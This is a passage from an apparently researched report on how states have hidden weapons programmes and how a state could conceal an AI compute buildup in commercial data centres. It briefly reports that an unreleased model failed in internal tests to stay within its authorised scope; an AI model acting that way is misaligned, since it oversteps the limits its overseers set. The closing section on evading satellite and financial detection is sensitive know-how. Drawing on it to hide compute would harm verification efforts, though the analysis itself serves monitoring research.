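The tunnels protected the machinery. The Allies never bombed them directly, and the US Strategic Bombing Survey judged that even a well-executed attack would have stopped work only temporarily. The factory was more vulnerable outside the tunnels, because it relied on power stations about 16 km away, a single factory in Austria for its pumps, and rail for all transport. The Allies did not identify the pump factory, but their estimates of V-weapon production were within 10% of the German figures. Those estimates were far more accurate than the ones for aircraft, perhaps partly because the Allies could count the missiles that landed.

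Daimler-Benz made engine parts in a gypsum mine near Heidelberg. Damp air damaged the precision machines, and the draughts needed to dry the air made the workers ill. In March 1945 a raid on a nearby railway bridge barely damaged the mine but cut its power cables, water supply and access road. The managers concluded that an underground plant without its own power, water, foundry and transport was "a hopeless undertaking."

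### China's Third Front

In 1964 Mao Zedong feared that the United States, which was getting more involved in Vietnam, might attack China. Most Chinese industry was near the coast or in the north-east, where bombers could easily reach it. The government began to build a second industrial base in the mountains of the interior, which it called the Third Front. Fear of the Soviet Union soon became another reason to continue, and the programme lasted until about 1980.

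Chinese planners told factory managers to build near mountains, to disperse, and to put the most important equipment in caves. Germany had scattered existing factories in an emergency, whereas China designed new ones to be scattered. The Second Automobile Works, for instance, spread its workshops along valleys in the hills of Hubei province. The war that China had prepared for never came, but managers had to move parts between the workshops for decades.

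Chinese sources usually put total spending on the Third Front at about 205 billion yuan, around two-fifths of state investment in construction in those years. Most of this went on railways, mines, steel and other civilian industry. NTI reports that one-fifth, or 28 billion yuan between 1965 and 1980, apparently went to defence, which implies a smaller total of 140 billion. The economist Barry Naughton estimated in 1988 that Chinese industrial output was 10 to 15% lower than it would have been without the Third Front. Any such estimate depends on a guess about what China would have done with the money instead, but even 10% is a large loss.

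The government kept quiet about the Third Front and gave many factories code numbers, but it mainly wanted the factories to survive a war. American satellites could photograph a steelworks or a new railway, but the photographs could not easily show that hundreds of separate projects belonged to one programme. Foreign scholars described the programme as a whole only in the 1980s, when they had Chinese sources.

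### Plant 816

The most ambitious Third Front project was Plant 816, a plutonium plant inside a mountain at Fuling, near Chongqing. The government approved it in 1966 and began construction the following year. The plant was to hold reactors and probably the equipment for extracting plutonium from their fuel. Smithsonian Magazine's *Tour World's Biggest Manmade Cave China* reports that some 60,000 soldiers removed about 1.5 million cubic metres of earth and rock, and that at least 70 people died.

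The plant was clearly designed to survive a nuclear war. According to Our China Story's *World's largest underground nuclear plant in China's Chongqing*, its core had more than 150 metres of rock above it and could withstand a one-megaton hydrogen bomb exploding in the air. An explosion in the air is easier to withstand than one on the ground, which sends much more of its energy into the rock.

Published costs for the plant differ by a factor of about a hundred. An article on MagLoft cites a government figure of 740 million yuan, while the South China Morning Post's *China rebrands cold war nuclear bunker as tourist attraction* gives 80 billion yuan. The higher figure is nearly three times what NTI reports for all Third Front defence spending, so it is probably a mistake or calculated on a very different price basis. The lower figure would be 2.6% of that spending, which is more believable.

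China cancelled Plant 816 in 1984, when it was about 85% complete. *China Historical Plutonium Production* attributes the cancellation to delays caused by building underground. The danger of war had also receded, and China already had two plutonium complexes, at Jiuquan and near Guangyuan. Part of the plant became a fertiliser factory.

Foreign researchers knew about Jiuquan and Guangyuan, but Podvig (2010), in *Project 816*, writes that the third site was not publicly known until China opened it to tourists in April 2010, 43 years after digging began. Secrecy News (2010) dates its declassification to 2002 or 2003, so the news took a few years to spread abroad. An American government centre that monitors foreign media then based a report on Chinese television programmes about the site. These sources don't show whether American intelligence had already secretly spotted it.

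Plant 816 stayed secret longer than any other plant described here, but it never had to be hidden while running. A working reactor heats water, and extracting plutonium releases gases that other countries can sometimes detect. A commentator quoted in bne IntelliNews' *Project 816* says the only visible signs were modest tunnel entrances and a chimney, but he adds that the reactor would have needed a third of the neighbouring river's water for cooling. Even if he exaggerates, the warmed river water would have been hard to hide.

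### Natanz and Fordow

Iran's underground plants enrich uranium in centrifuges, machines that spin uranium gas to separate its lighter and heavier atoms. On 14 August 2002 an exiled opposition group, the National Council of Resistance of Iran, announced at a press conference in Washington that Iran was building a secret nuclear site near Natanz. Construction had begun about two years earlier. IAEA inspectors visited in February 2003 and saw two halls with room for about 50,000 centrifuges. Iran was covering the halls with concrete and several metres of earth.

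Western intelligence services had probably noticed the site before the exiles spoke, and many writers suspect that one of these services gave the exiles the information. No government has said when it first knew. Iran argued that it did not yet have to report Natanz, under the same six-month rule that had applied to Iraq. But inspectors later discovered that Iran had already broken the rules by testing centrifuges with undeclared uranium at a workshop in Tehran.

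The second plant, Fordow, is in a mountain near Qom, under an estimated 80 to 90 metres of rock. Iran told the IAEA about it in a short letter on 21 September 2009, without giving the location. Four days later the American, British and French leaders announced where it was. American officials said they had been watching it for several years, and Iran had probably sent the letter because it had learned that they knew. Iran maintained that it had started the project in 2007, but satellite images showed building work there between 2002 and 2004, and again from 2006.

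### Why Fordow's size mattered

President Barack Obama said that the size of the plant did not fit a peaceful programme, and simple arithmetic supports him. Engineers measure enrichment effort in separative work units (SWU). Each of Iran's centrifuges at that time could do roughly 1 SWU a year, and Iran had designed Fordow for about 3,000 of them, so the plant could do about 3,000 SWU a year.

| Task | Work needed | Time at Fordow |
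|---|---|---|
| One year's fuel for a large power reactor | About 100,000 SWU | 33 years |
| Uranium for one bomb, starting from natural uranium | About 5,000 SWU | 20 months |
| Uranium for one bomb, starting from reactor-grade uranium | About 1,400 SWU | Under 6 months |

The plant was therefore far too small to supply a power station but large enough for a bomb programme. Natanz was harder to judge by size, because a plant with 50,000 centrifuges could supply either.

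Iran replied that Fordow was a reserve, so that it could go on enriching if someone bombed Natanz. This explanation was not absurd, since Israel had openly discussed bombing Natanz and a reserve plant does not have to fuel a reactor. The secrecy looks suspicious because the rock would have protected the plant just as well if inspectors had known about it, but Iran could answer that telling the inspectors would have revealed the location to Israel. Iran also gave the IAEA several different accounts of what Fordow would produce. The plant's size counts strongly against ordinary fuel production, but it does not by itself prove that Iran had decided to build a bomb.

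Iran began enriching uranium at Fordow at the end of 2011, more than two years after the plant's exposure. The site was no longer secret, so by then Iran must have valued it for the protection the rock provided.

### The strikes of 2025

Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025. At Natanz it destroyed a small enrichment plant above ground and the electricity supply for the halls below. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, said the sudden loss of power might have wrecked the underground centrifuges, which spin so fast that an uncontrolled stop can break them. The Mittelwerk had also relied on electricity from outside.

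On 22 June American aircraft dropped twelve bombs of about 13.6 tonnes each on Fordow and two more on Natanz. They were the heaviest conventional bombs the United States had for buried targets. Satellite images showed the craters but not the condition of the underground halls. A leaked early assessment by the Defense Intelligence Agency estimated that the attacks had set Iran back by only months, while the Pentagon said in July that the delay was closer to two years. Grossi expected severe damage at Fordow because centrifuges are so sensitive to vibration, which can damage them even if the rock keeps the hall standing.

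The enriched uranium was easier to hide, because it fits into containers that people can store in a tunnel or drive away. The IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg enriched to 60%, close to the level used in weapons, when the attacks began. By the agency's usual measure, that would be enough for about ten bombs if Iran enriched it further.

Before the war, inspectors visited Natanz and Fordow regularly, so outsiders knew how many centrifuges were running and how much enriched uranium they had produced. In early July 2025 Iran suspended cooperation and the remaining inspectors left. They later returned to some undamaged sites but not to the bombed plants, and in November the IAEA reported that it could no longer account for the enriched uranium. It still could not when the United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026.

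Satellite images also showed continued digging at another mountain near Natanz. Inspectors had never visited the site, where Iran had said in 2020 that it would build a centrifuge assembly plant. Although the site is publicly known, its eventual size and purpose are secret.

The main figures for the three countries are as follows:

| | Germany, 1943–45 | China, from 1964 | Iran, from about 2000 |
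|---|---|---|---|
| Time to build | 2 months for a forest factory; 4 months to the first V-2s, in existing tunnels | 17 years of work on Plant 816, unfinished | About 6 years to first enrichment at Natanz; about 5 at Fordow after work resumed in 2006 |
| Penalty in cost or output | About 13% of aircraft output, perhaps nothing on balance; thirteen times the cost per m² underground; at least 20,000 deaths in the Mittelbau camps | About two-fifths of state construction investment; perhaps 10–15% of later industrial output | Cost unknown; Fordow had room for only about 6% as many centrifuges as Natanz |
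| Hidden from outsiders | Location of many small plants; total aircraft output | Existence of Plant 816; overall scale of the Third Front | Existence of both plants at first; since June 2025, their condition and the whereabouts of the uranium |
| How outsiders found out | Allied investigators examined plants and records in 1945 | China declassified Plant 816 in 2002 or 2003 and opened it to tourists in 2010 | Exiles revealed Natanz in 2002; Western intelligence found Fordow several years before 2009 |

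## What the historical cases have in common and where they differ

The table compares ten attempts to hide strategic capacity. The years before exposure run from the start of the hidden work until outsiders had a reliable account from inspectors, documents, a senior insider or the government itself. A response means a step beyond complaining by rival governments, such as a penalty, an attack or a visit they had to press for.

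| Case | What the state hid | People involved | Years before authoritative exposure | What exposed it | Years until rivals responded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany at home, from 1919 | Size of arms stocks; purpose of staff offices, clubs and police units | Tens of thousands or more | About 4 for the General Staff | Inspections and informers | About 1 (Allies stayed in the Cologne zone) |
| German arms work abroad, from 1921 | Existence of some sites; user of others | Nearly 1,000 Germans at Lipetsk alone | About 5 | Junkers' memorandum, then press and parliament | No response before Germany announced its rearmament in 1935 |
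| Biopreparat, from 1974 | Purpose and size | 30,000–40,000 | About 15 | A defector | Just over 1 (visits to four sites) |
| Soviet defence spending, from before 1960 | Size | Two or three knew the total | About 30 | The Soviet government | Rivals were already arming |
| Iraq's uranium enrichment, from 1981 | Existence | Uncertain | About 10 | A defector, satellite images and inspectors | Under 1 (forced dismantling) |
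| Al Hakam, from 1988 | Purpose | Uncertain | About 7 | Purchase records | About 1 (demolition) |
| German forest aircraft plants, from 1944 | Existence | About 1,000 at a plant | About 1 | Allied investigators after the war | The war was over |
| Plant 816, from 1966 | Existence | 60,000 soldiers | About 36 | The Chinese government | China had already cancelled it |
| Natanz, from about 2000 | Existence | Uncertain | 2–3 | Exiles, then inspectors | About 4 (UN sanctions) |
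| Fordow, from 2006 | Existence | Uncertain | About 3, or 7 counting earlier digging | Western intelligence | Under 1 (further UN sanctions) |

The two longest-kept secrets, Plant 816 and total Soviet defence spending, became public only when the governments chose to disclose them. In some other cases, foreign governments probably knew well before the secret became public. American officials said they had watched Fordow for several years before announcing its existence.

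### Does purpose stay hidden longer than existence?

Outsiders usually learn what a plant is for after they learn that it exists, but the gap varies. Inspectors knew about Al Hakam for about four years before Iraq admitted what it had made there. Iraq admitted having calutrons in July 1991, and inspectors found bomb design papers less than three months later, in September. Plant 816 stayed hidden for decades, but once China disclosed it, nobody had much reason to dispute its purpose.

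The gap seems to be long when a facility could plausibly do the civilian job its owner claims. Evidence from many more countries supports this. Alex Bollfrass compared how American, British, and West and East German intelligence tracked foreign nuclear programmes during the Cold War, and he describes the results in Good Authority. The agencies were more likely to misjudge programmes that also produced nuclear energy, and collecting more information on large programmes did not seem to make up for their complexity.

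Sometimes a state has no settled purpose for others to discover. According to *Separating isotope facts from fallacies*, a study of intelligence assessments of India and Argentina, India exploded a nuclear device in 1974, called it peaceful, and apparently decided to build an arsenal only in 1989. Full access to India's files in 1975 would have revealed an option to build weapons, but no decision to do so. Argentina probably never intended to build a bomb, although parts of its government may have wanted to be able to. The study also found that more information about intentions did not in itself make the assessments more accurate.

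The size of a buildup can stay hidden even after its existence and purpose are known. It was well known that Germany was building warplanes in 1944 and that the Soviet Union was building tanks in 1975. But the Allies badly underestimated the number of German warplanes, and the CIA had to roughly double its estimate of the cost of Soviet defence.

### Insiders, purchase records and photographs

Insiders helped expose at least four of the ten cases. Natanz would be a fifth if the exiles had their own source rather than passing on what an intelligence service had told them. Insiders also helped at later stages. According to *The origin of Iraq's nuclear weapons program*, a second defector told Western intelligence in September 1991 where to find 25,000 documents, some of which confirmed that Iraq had worked on weapons.

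That polemical paper questions whether two defectors could have been responsible for the most important discoveries, and suggests that Western governments already knew a good deal. The American agencies' surprise is evidence against this, but defectors are a convenient public explanation for information that came from a more sensitive source.

Purchase records were the main evidence in only one case, Al Hakam, and Bollfrass found that intelligence assessments were typically less accurate for programmes that relied heavily on imports. British and American intelligence watched the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan from the start of his career as an importer of nuclear equipment, and still underestimated Pakistan's progress. At Al Hakam, the UN inspectors knew which plant they were asking about and had records from the foreign suppliers. They could also demand that Iraq explain where the growth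 medium had gone, whereas intelligence analysts usually can't demand an explanation from anyone.

The table probably understates the role of photographs, because a defector may write a memoir, while a government has good reasons not to reveal what its satellites saw. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) concludes from expert opinion and past cases that the IAEA seems to find undeclared nuclear sites mainly through tips from national intelligence services. The agency rarely discloses the sources behind these tips, but some must have been agents and others images or intercepted messages.

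The cases suggest that insiders are much better than photographs at revealing an activity's purpose. Photographs are more useful when the activity needs large or unusual structures. According to *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, AI research seems harder to detect than its historical counterparts because, of its inputs, only chips and data centres have much of a physical footprint.

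In Bollfrass's data, stricter IAEA inspections tended to go with better intelligence assessments. He thinks the presence of inspectors makes secret work much harder to conceal, even if they are only checking the accounts of declared plants.

### Know-how or mass output?

Most of the secret programmes produced little. In 1931, after a decade of evasion, Germany had ten tanks and 70 military aircraft. Its work abroad was more valuable for the officers and designers it trained. Stepnogorsk could in theory have made 300 tonnes of anthrax in ten months but never went into full production, and Plant 816 never ran.

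Secrecy was only one reason these programs produced little. The German army was short of money, Soviet planners reserved much of Stepnogorsk's capacity for a war that never came, and China cancelled Plant 816 partly because it no longer expected to be attacked. There are also clear cases of mass production in secret. German industry delivered nearly 40,000 aircraft in 1944, and the Allies could not find its forest plants. But Germany was already at war and needed to hide only where the aircraft were made. A government that has to hide a whole air force cannot fly it in large formations or train thousands of pilots without someone noticing.

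The amount a state needs also depends on the weapon. Ten tanks would have been no use to Germany against France, whereas Al Hakam made 8,425 litres of concentrated anthrax in one year, and Fordow could have enriched enough uranium for a bomb in about 20 months. Germany's experience is therefore a good guide to weapons that armies need by the thousand, but not to weapons that matter in small quantities, because one secret plant may be able to make all the state needs.

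### Why exposure often changed little

In December 1926, newspapers accurately reported German arms work in Russia, but the Allies did nothing because they were divided and wanted good relations with Germany.

Even a united and determined rival may have no good way to stop a programme. According to a CIA article on the role of intelligence in nuclear policy, American policymakers concluded this, "rightly or wrongly," about North Korea, Israel, India and Pakistan once their weapons programmes were fully under way.

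Exposure had much greater consequences when the other side already had leverage over the state. Iraq had lost a war and could not sell its oil freely, so inspectors could demolish Al Hakam. Taiwan is an even clearer example because it depended on the United States for its defence. In January 1988 the deputy director of its nuclear research institute, who had been informing the CIA, left for the United States. Within months, Taiwan shut down the reactor at the centre of its nuclear programme under American pressure.

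The effect of defections on Biopreparat is harder to judge. Boris Yeltsin ordered an end to the work less than three years after the first defection, but the Soviet Union had collapsed in the meantime, and he might have given the same order without any defectors.

*Separating isotope facts from fallacies* notes that sanctions and strikes work best in a programme's early stages, so a long delay in finding one may itself explain a weak response. In 1962, the CIA failed to warn that the Soviet Union would put missiles in Cuba, but its analysts identified them before they were operational. Bollfrass thinks this probably improved the odds of a peaceful outcome to the missile crisis.

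### Running the leak formula backwards

Biopreparat kept its secret longer than its size would suggest. The programme had about 30,000 people, and about fifteen years passed before Vladimir Pasechnik defected. Scott Sagan, a political scientist who studies insider threats, says betrayal is unlikely on any given day but very likely over time, according to Stanford News' *Insider threats often go undetected in high-security organizations, Stanford scholar finds* (2017).

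That makes 30,000 × 15 = 450,000 person-years in which someone could have talked. If each insider had a 1 in 10,000 chance of talking in a given year, the expected number of leaks would be 45, and the chance of having none would be less than one in a billion billion. The true rate must have been far lower, or far fewer than 30,000 people had anything to reveal.

The formula can also give an estimate of the rate. Suppose that there was an even chance of a leak within the fifteen years. Then, with *p* as the yearly chance that one insider talks,

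(1 − *p*)^450,000 = 0.5, so *p* ≈ 0.693 / 450,000 ≈ 1.5 in a million.

This rate is about 65 times lower than 1 in 10,000, and less than half of the lowest rate that Grimes estimated from American scandals. (His version of the formula gives 1.6 in a million here.) Because the estimate rests on one defection, the real rate could be several times higher or lower. But even at 7 in a million, the chance of fifteen years of silence would have been only about 4%, so bad luck for Western intelligence cannot plausibly explain the difference between this estimate and 1 in 10,000.

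The number of insiders is a much bigger uncertainty, because many employees made ordinary medicines or believed the cover story.

| People who understood the secret | Yearly chance per person that gives an even chance of a leak in 15 years |
|---|---|
| 30,000 | 1.5 in a million |
| 9,000 (the key scientists and engineers) | 5 in a million |
| 2,000 | 23 in a million |
| 460 | 100 in a million, or 1 in 10,000 |

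If only about 460 people had known enough to expose the programme, their silence would need no special explanation. The number was probably higher, since the organisation had several secret institutes, but nobody has a good count.

The calculation also assumes a constant staff whose members are equally likely to talk and decide independently, and it leaves out any earlier informant whom nobody believed. If the staff grew steadily from almost nothing to 30,000, the rate would double to 3 in a million. Grimes's original curves for a shrinking group of conspirators wrongly showed the chance of exposure falling after a certain point, even though a leak cannot be undone. Grimes (2016) fixed this in *Correction* by adding up the risk over time, which leaves the result for a constant staff unchanged.

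A closed society lowers both the number of people who know and the chance that any of them will talk. Soviet scientists could rarely travel, had no opposition newspaper or parliament to approach, and risked severe punishment. Suppose 1,000 Germans knew about the arms work in Russia during the five years before it leaked. The same method then gives a rate of about 140 in a million, or 27 times the rate for Biopreparat's 9,000 key staff. The 1,000 is a guess, and Junkers had a business grievance that few Soviet scientists could have had. Still, Germany had a free press and a parliament where a member could read out the charges, and these very likely made some difference.

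### How often do intelligence agencies get it wrong?

Ten cases are too few to show how well governments usually detect hidden programmes, and larger studies of nuclear intelligence disagree. Alexander Montgomery and Adam Mount examined American estimates in "Misestimation" (2014). An early version of the study, *Misunderestimation* (2006), covered sixteen of the twenty-five states thought to have tried to develop nuclear weapons and found that the United States had overestimated programmes much more often than it had underestimated them or judged them correctly, mainly for policy-related reasons. Koch's 2010 magazine article about the research, *Weapons grade*, put the number of overestimates at nine, which leaves seven underestimates and correct estimates combined.

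At the time, Montgomery doubted the American claim that North Korea, one of the nine, was enriching uranium. In November 2010, North Korea showed visiting American scientists a hall that it said held 2,000 working centrifuges. Any such count is provisional, because an apparent overestimate can turn out to be correct.

Bollfrass reached almost the opposite conclusion. By his calculations, American and British estimates were right well over 90% of the time, and since the 1960s underestimates had been ten times as common as overestimates. *Learning to Predict Proliferation* (2021) examines close to 200 American assessments of foreign intentions between 1957 and 1966. Almost 80% of those it could test were correct, or about 75% under another way of classifying the countries, reported in its online appendix. Accuracy rose from very poor in the late 1950s to high in the 1960s, which the study attributes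 to learning from early failures.

The studies partly count different things. Giving each country one verdict weights a notorious failure as heavily as a long run of correct reports, whereas counting each report separately does not. An agency can also be right in most of its reports and still be poor at detecting secret programmes. For example, if it assesses 100 countries, ten of which have secret programmes, and always reports that there is no programme, it is right 90% of the time but misses all ten.

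Agencies also seem better at judging whether a country might build a weapon than at predicting when. In 1945 American intelligence thought 1953 was the most likely date for a Soviet bomb, and General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, expected it to take twenty years. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949. War on the Rocks' *(W)Archives* links such guesses to a low opinion of Soviet industry. In 1969 British intelligence promised six months' warning of an Indian test in the atmosphere and longer for a full-scale underground test, but said India could hide preparations for a simple demonstration. India arguably did this in 1974, and Britain had no warning.

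Whether analysts overestimate or underestimate a buildup depends partly on which mistake seems more dangerous. The CIA's *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities* describes how analysts leaned towards the worst plausible case, because underestimating the most serious threat could lead to defeat. *Separating isotope facts from fallacies* found that analysts did not generally exaggerate in the cases it studied, except when they expected an arms race.

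Individual officials tend to see threats that are not there. In *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Friedman (2025) analysed more than 60,000 judgments by national security officials from over forty NATO allies and partners. The officials were overwhelmingly overconfident and especially prone to false positives, much like the general public. This fits the American mistake about Iraq in 2002. The finding is compatible with Bollfrass, since an agency's formal report passes through many hands and may lose some individual biases.

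### The programmes nobody has found

Historians can study only the hidden programmes that have come to light, so they probably underestimate how long such programmes stay secret. Suppose ten programmes began in 2000 and outsiders discover them after 5, 10, 15 and so on up to 50 years. By 2026 five of them have come to light, after an average of 15 years, while the average for all ten is 27.5 years.

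No one knows how many programmes are missing. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* argues that there are probably few well-kept secrets among nuclear sites. That is plausible, because nuclear programmes need unusual materials and many countries look for them. The argument is less reassuring for biological weapons, which can be made in an ordinary fermentation plant.

The collapse or defeat of a government partly solves the problem, because investigators may then see its files whether or not it kept its secrets well. Investigators who searched Germany after 1945 found forest factories that the Allies had missed, and those who searched Iraq after 2003 found much less than the invaders had expected. But governments that lose wars are not a representative sample, and Russia never opened the army's biological laboratories, even after the Soviet Union collapsed.

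The best-documented cases may also mislead in the other direction, by making intelligence agencies look worse than they are. Bollfrass points out that parliaments and journalists investigate intelligence failures much more often than successes. A programme that a foreign government found early and stopped with a private threat might leave almost no public trace.

For these reasons, readers cannot use the table to estimate the average time to discovery, the success rate of hidden programmes, the share that insiders expose, or the rate of leaks.

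Claims about what is possible are much safer. The Soviet Union hid the purpose of an organisation with some 30,000 staff for about fifteen years, and no undiscovered programme could change that. Comparisons within a single case also hold up well. UN inspectors had access to Al Hakam for years before the purchase records exposed it, so access to a dual-use plant is not always enough to learn its purpose.

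## How far commercial cloud growth can mask an AI buildup

Companies are openly building so many large data centres that a state might be able to expand its AI capacity secretly without a secret site. It could have an operator install more machines than the operator had announced, or take over machines that customers expected to use. Ordinary commercial growth would be a much more believable cover than Iraq's claim that its Al Hakam plant made animal feed.

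### Counting fans at Horinger

Epoch AI, a non-profit research institute, runs one of the most detailed public surveys of AI data centres. According to its *Methodology*, researchers usually learn of a site from news reports, company announcements or other databases, and then look for it in satellite images. After reading that Amazon was building data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, they searched images of the county for freshly cleared land. They identified the data centres there because the buildings matched those at an Amazon site in Indiana.

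A warehouse can be as large as a data centre, but it doesn't have the same combination of cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation. The cooling equipment is also the best outward guide to a site's size, because nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat. Epoch's researchers count the cooling units, measure their fans, and calculate

IT power = capacity of one cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead.

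IT power is the electricity the computers can draw, and the overhead allows for heat from lighting and power supplies. At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, seven cooling towers, each with two 5.5-metre fans, gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts (MW), almost exactly the figure implied by a permit.

Epoch AI has used the same method on a Huawei data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, China. Its *Huawei Horinger* dates the start of work to October 2023, when crews cleared the land after an official ceremony. The researchers concluded that the first building was running by June 2025, because coloured smears in a satellite image showed some of its fans turning. They counted a second building as running in May 2026, partly because cars were parked in front of it, and a third in August. They estimate that the three buildings have 170 MW of IT power and chips totalling about 81,000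 H100-equivalents (H100e). One H100e is the peak performance of an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip.

Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*, an article on a Spanish technology site, describes how Epoch checked its figures. The cooling equipment implied 286 MW for four buildings, including one not yet open. The substation could supply 304 MW and the backup generators 230 MW, so the three methods agree fairly well.

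However, Epoch expects the four buildings to have only 216 MW of IT power once all are running. The difference seems to come from a correction for empty racks, the frames that hold the machines. Epoch multiplies each building's capacity by about 76%, the reported share of racks in use across the Horinger area. If Huawei had filled every rack, the four buildings would have about 70 MW more than the estimate. They would look much the same from above, although their cooling systems would have to remove more heat.

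### What the survey misses

On 6 November 2026 Epoch AI estimated that its survey covered 45% of the world's AI compute (the processing capacity of specialised AI chips), with a 90% interval of 30% to 78%. A year earlier, when the survey included only thirteen American sites, Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) put coverage at about 15%.

The other half may be missing from Epoch's data without anyone hiding it, because Epoch concentrates on large sites opened since 2024. It acknowledges that many sites below 100 MW could together hold significant compute. An intelligence service with its own satellites and agents presumably covers more.

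Horinger is also weak evidence that researchers could find a data centre nobody had mentioned, because Huawei announced it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* concludes that ordinary satellite photographs are good for following construction, but poorly suited to finding data centres from scratch or tracking what happens once they are running. Researchers can certainly use them to correct a company's claims. In April 2025 the developer of a data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, announced that the steel structures were complete, but a photograph from earlier that month shows unfinished foundations.

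The power estimates are rough as well. Manufacturers' specifications suggest that a cooling unit's true capacity could be half or twice what Epoch's model predicts. The model did better against the available reference values, with results between 77% and 118% of them, but Epoch had tuned the model on those values. Epoch's own analysis suggests that 80% of its estimates of IT power are within a factor of 1.4 of the truth.

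Analysts can make larger mistakes when a design is unfamiliar. Epoch once calculated 1.5 gigawatts (GW) for a Microsoft building in Wisconsin, far too much for its size, because it had mistaken one type of cooler for another. Amazon's standard data centres have no obvious fans outside but can hold tens of thousands of chips. Tom's Hardware's *China builds massive 800-megawatt AI data center campus* describes another unusual design at Ulanqab, in Inner Mongolia, where a shared water loop replaces the usual central chiller plants. The heat still has to leave the building, but analysts can't measure that heat until they learn what the new equipment looks like.

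### How much an operator could add unnoticed

Epoch AI estimates that a data centre costs $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, of which $26 billion is for servers and networks and $12 billion for the building, land and utilities. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest about $725 billion in 2026, up from $410 billion in 2025, according to Financial Times figures that Tom's Hardware reported after the companies' first-quarter results. A secret addition would compare with those plans as follows:

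| | 200 MW added | 1 GW added |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | $7.6 billion | $38 billion |
| Share of the four firms' planned investment | 1% | 5% |
| Share of the increase over 2025 | 2% | 12% |
| Share of one firm's plan, if all four were equal | 4% | 21% |

An analyst who knew only the four-firm total could easily overlook an extra gigawatt. Analysts who followed each company would be much more likely to notice it, because a single company would have to explain about a fifth of its budget for one year, or a tenth in each of two years. The company could save money by filling empty racks in an existing building, which would cost $26 billion per gigawatt.

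The physical estimates could also miss a hidden addition. Suppose an operator announces a 1 GW data centre but secretly installs 1.2 GW of machines. If Epoch's errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with 80% of them within a factor of 1.4, Epoch would estimate 1.2 GW or more for about one in four sites that really had 1 GW. An estimate of 1.2 GW would therefore be poor evidence that the operator was hiding anything.

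The same addition would be riskier for the operator at many sites, because independent errors in the size estimates partly cancel out. With ten equal sites, the average estimate should be within about 11% of the truth 80% of the time. If the operator had added nothing, the ten sites would look 20% too large on average only about once in seventy times. These figures probably overstate the accuracy, since Epoch uses the same cooling models everywhere. If all ten sites had an unfamiliar design, the estimates could all be wrong in the same direction.

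An extra 200 MW can power a large amount of compute. Horinger has about 480 H100e per megawatt, and Xataka reports that Nvidia's latest chips are about 2.5 times as efficient as Huawei's. With those Nvidia chips, 200 MW would provide about 240,000 H100e. According to Epoch AI's list of record holders, no data centre had that much before June 2025.

Outsiders sometimes catch an operator installing more equipment than it has permission for. In April 2025, aerial photographs of Colossus, a data centre that the AI company xAI had built in Memphis, showed 35 gas turbines. The Federation of American Scientists reports that xAI had permission for 15. Outsiders could detect the excess because someone had arranged a flight for this purpose, the turbines stood outdoors in view of aircraft, and there was a permit to compare the count with. It is harder to accuse an operator of exceeding its planned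 capacity if it never publishes that figure.

### Customers and researchers on the same chips

A state could avoid most of these traces by using machines that are already running. AI developers use chips to train models by adjusting them on large amounts of data, to run the finished models for customers, and to run models internally to test ideas and write code. Epoch AI defines an AI data centre as a place that may do any of this work.

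Engineers at a data centre can switch a group of chips to a different job in minutes or hours, without the new machinery that a Soviet tractor plant needed to build tanks. However, training a very large model requires fast links between chips, which a site designed only to serve customers may lack. A state whose models do research by writing programs and running experiments could still use many of the same machines and connections as a commercial service.

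The user can change just as easily, because customers can reach many systems remotely through cloud services, as *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) notes. SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, now owns Colossus 1, the first part of the Memphis site, but Epoch AI lists its user as Anthropic, a competing AI developer. That arrangement is public, but Epoch says many others are secret, so even a perfect analysis of a building may not show who uses it or how much of it they use. For example, the campus at Ulanqab is for two internet companies that Tom's Hardware does not name.

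Outsiders also find it hard to judge what an AI company has achieved. In October 2026 OpenAI published *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, with 722 manuscripts written by a model it had not released. Until then, mathematicians outside the company could not have known how much the model had done. Many of the manuscripts came with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step, and according to The Next Web, OpenAI warned that results without such proofs might contain errors. A few days before the manuscripts came out, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI was shelving the planned release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, that model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope.

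These examples show that a company can have a much more capable model than the public knows about while its buildings look the same as before. However, the companies were temporarily keeping commercial work private, as is normal, rather than running covert AI projects for a state, and they had reasons to publicise their successes.

### What a diversion would disturb

Someone might notice if a cloud provider took machines away from paying customers, and how soon would depend on how much capacity was idle. The Chinese technology company Tencent has estimated that Chinese computing centres use their AI chips less than 30% of the time on average, according to *Mongolia Interior, la región china que pasa de la ganadería* (2026), an article in the Paraguayan newspaper ABC Color. The same article describes Xuanwu Zhisuan, a company at Horinger that keeps only 10% more capacity than its customers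 have ordered.

Suppose two cloud operators each have 100,000 chips, and the state secretly takes 20,000 from each. The first operator's chips are in use 30% of the time, so about 70,000 are idle on average and customers might not notice the loss. The second keeps a reserve equal to 10% of the chips it has under contract. That means about 91,000 chips are under contract and only 9,000 are spare, so it would fall 11,000 short. Low average use overstates spare capacity, though, because customers may be renting chips they use inefficiently, and demand may be much higher at certain hours.

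Idle chips draw more power and give off more heat when they start working. A power company would see the higher consumption, but it could reasonably assume that the data centre had found more customers.

Rapid growth makes diversion easier because the operator can withhold new machines before any customer relies on them. If its capacity doubles in a year from 100,000 to 200,000 chips and it secretly reserves 10,000, its customers still get 90% more than before. A shortage might push up rental prices, but so would a rise in demand. Growth this fast is realistic, since official figures cited by ABC Color show that compute in Inner Mongolia nearly quadrupled in the two years to August 2026.

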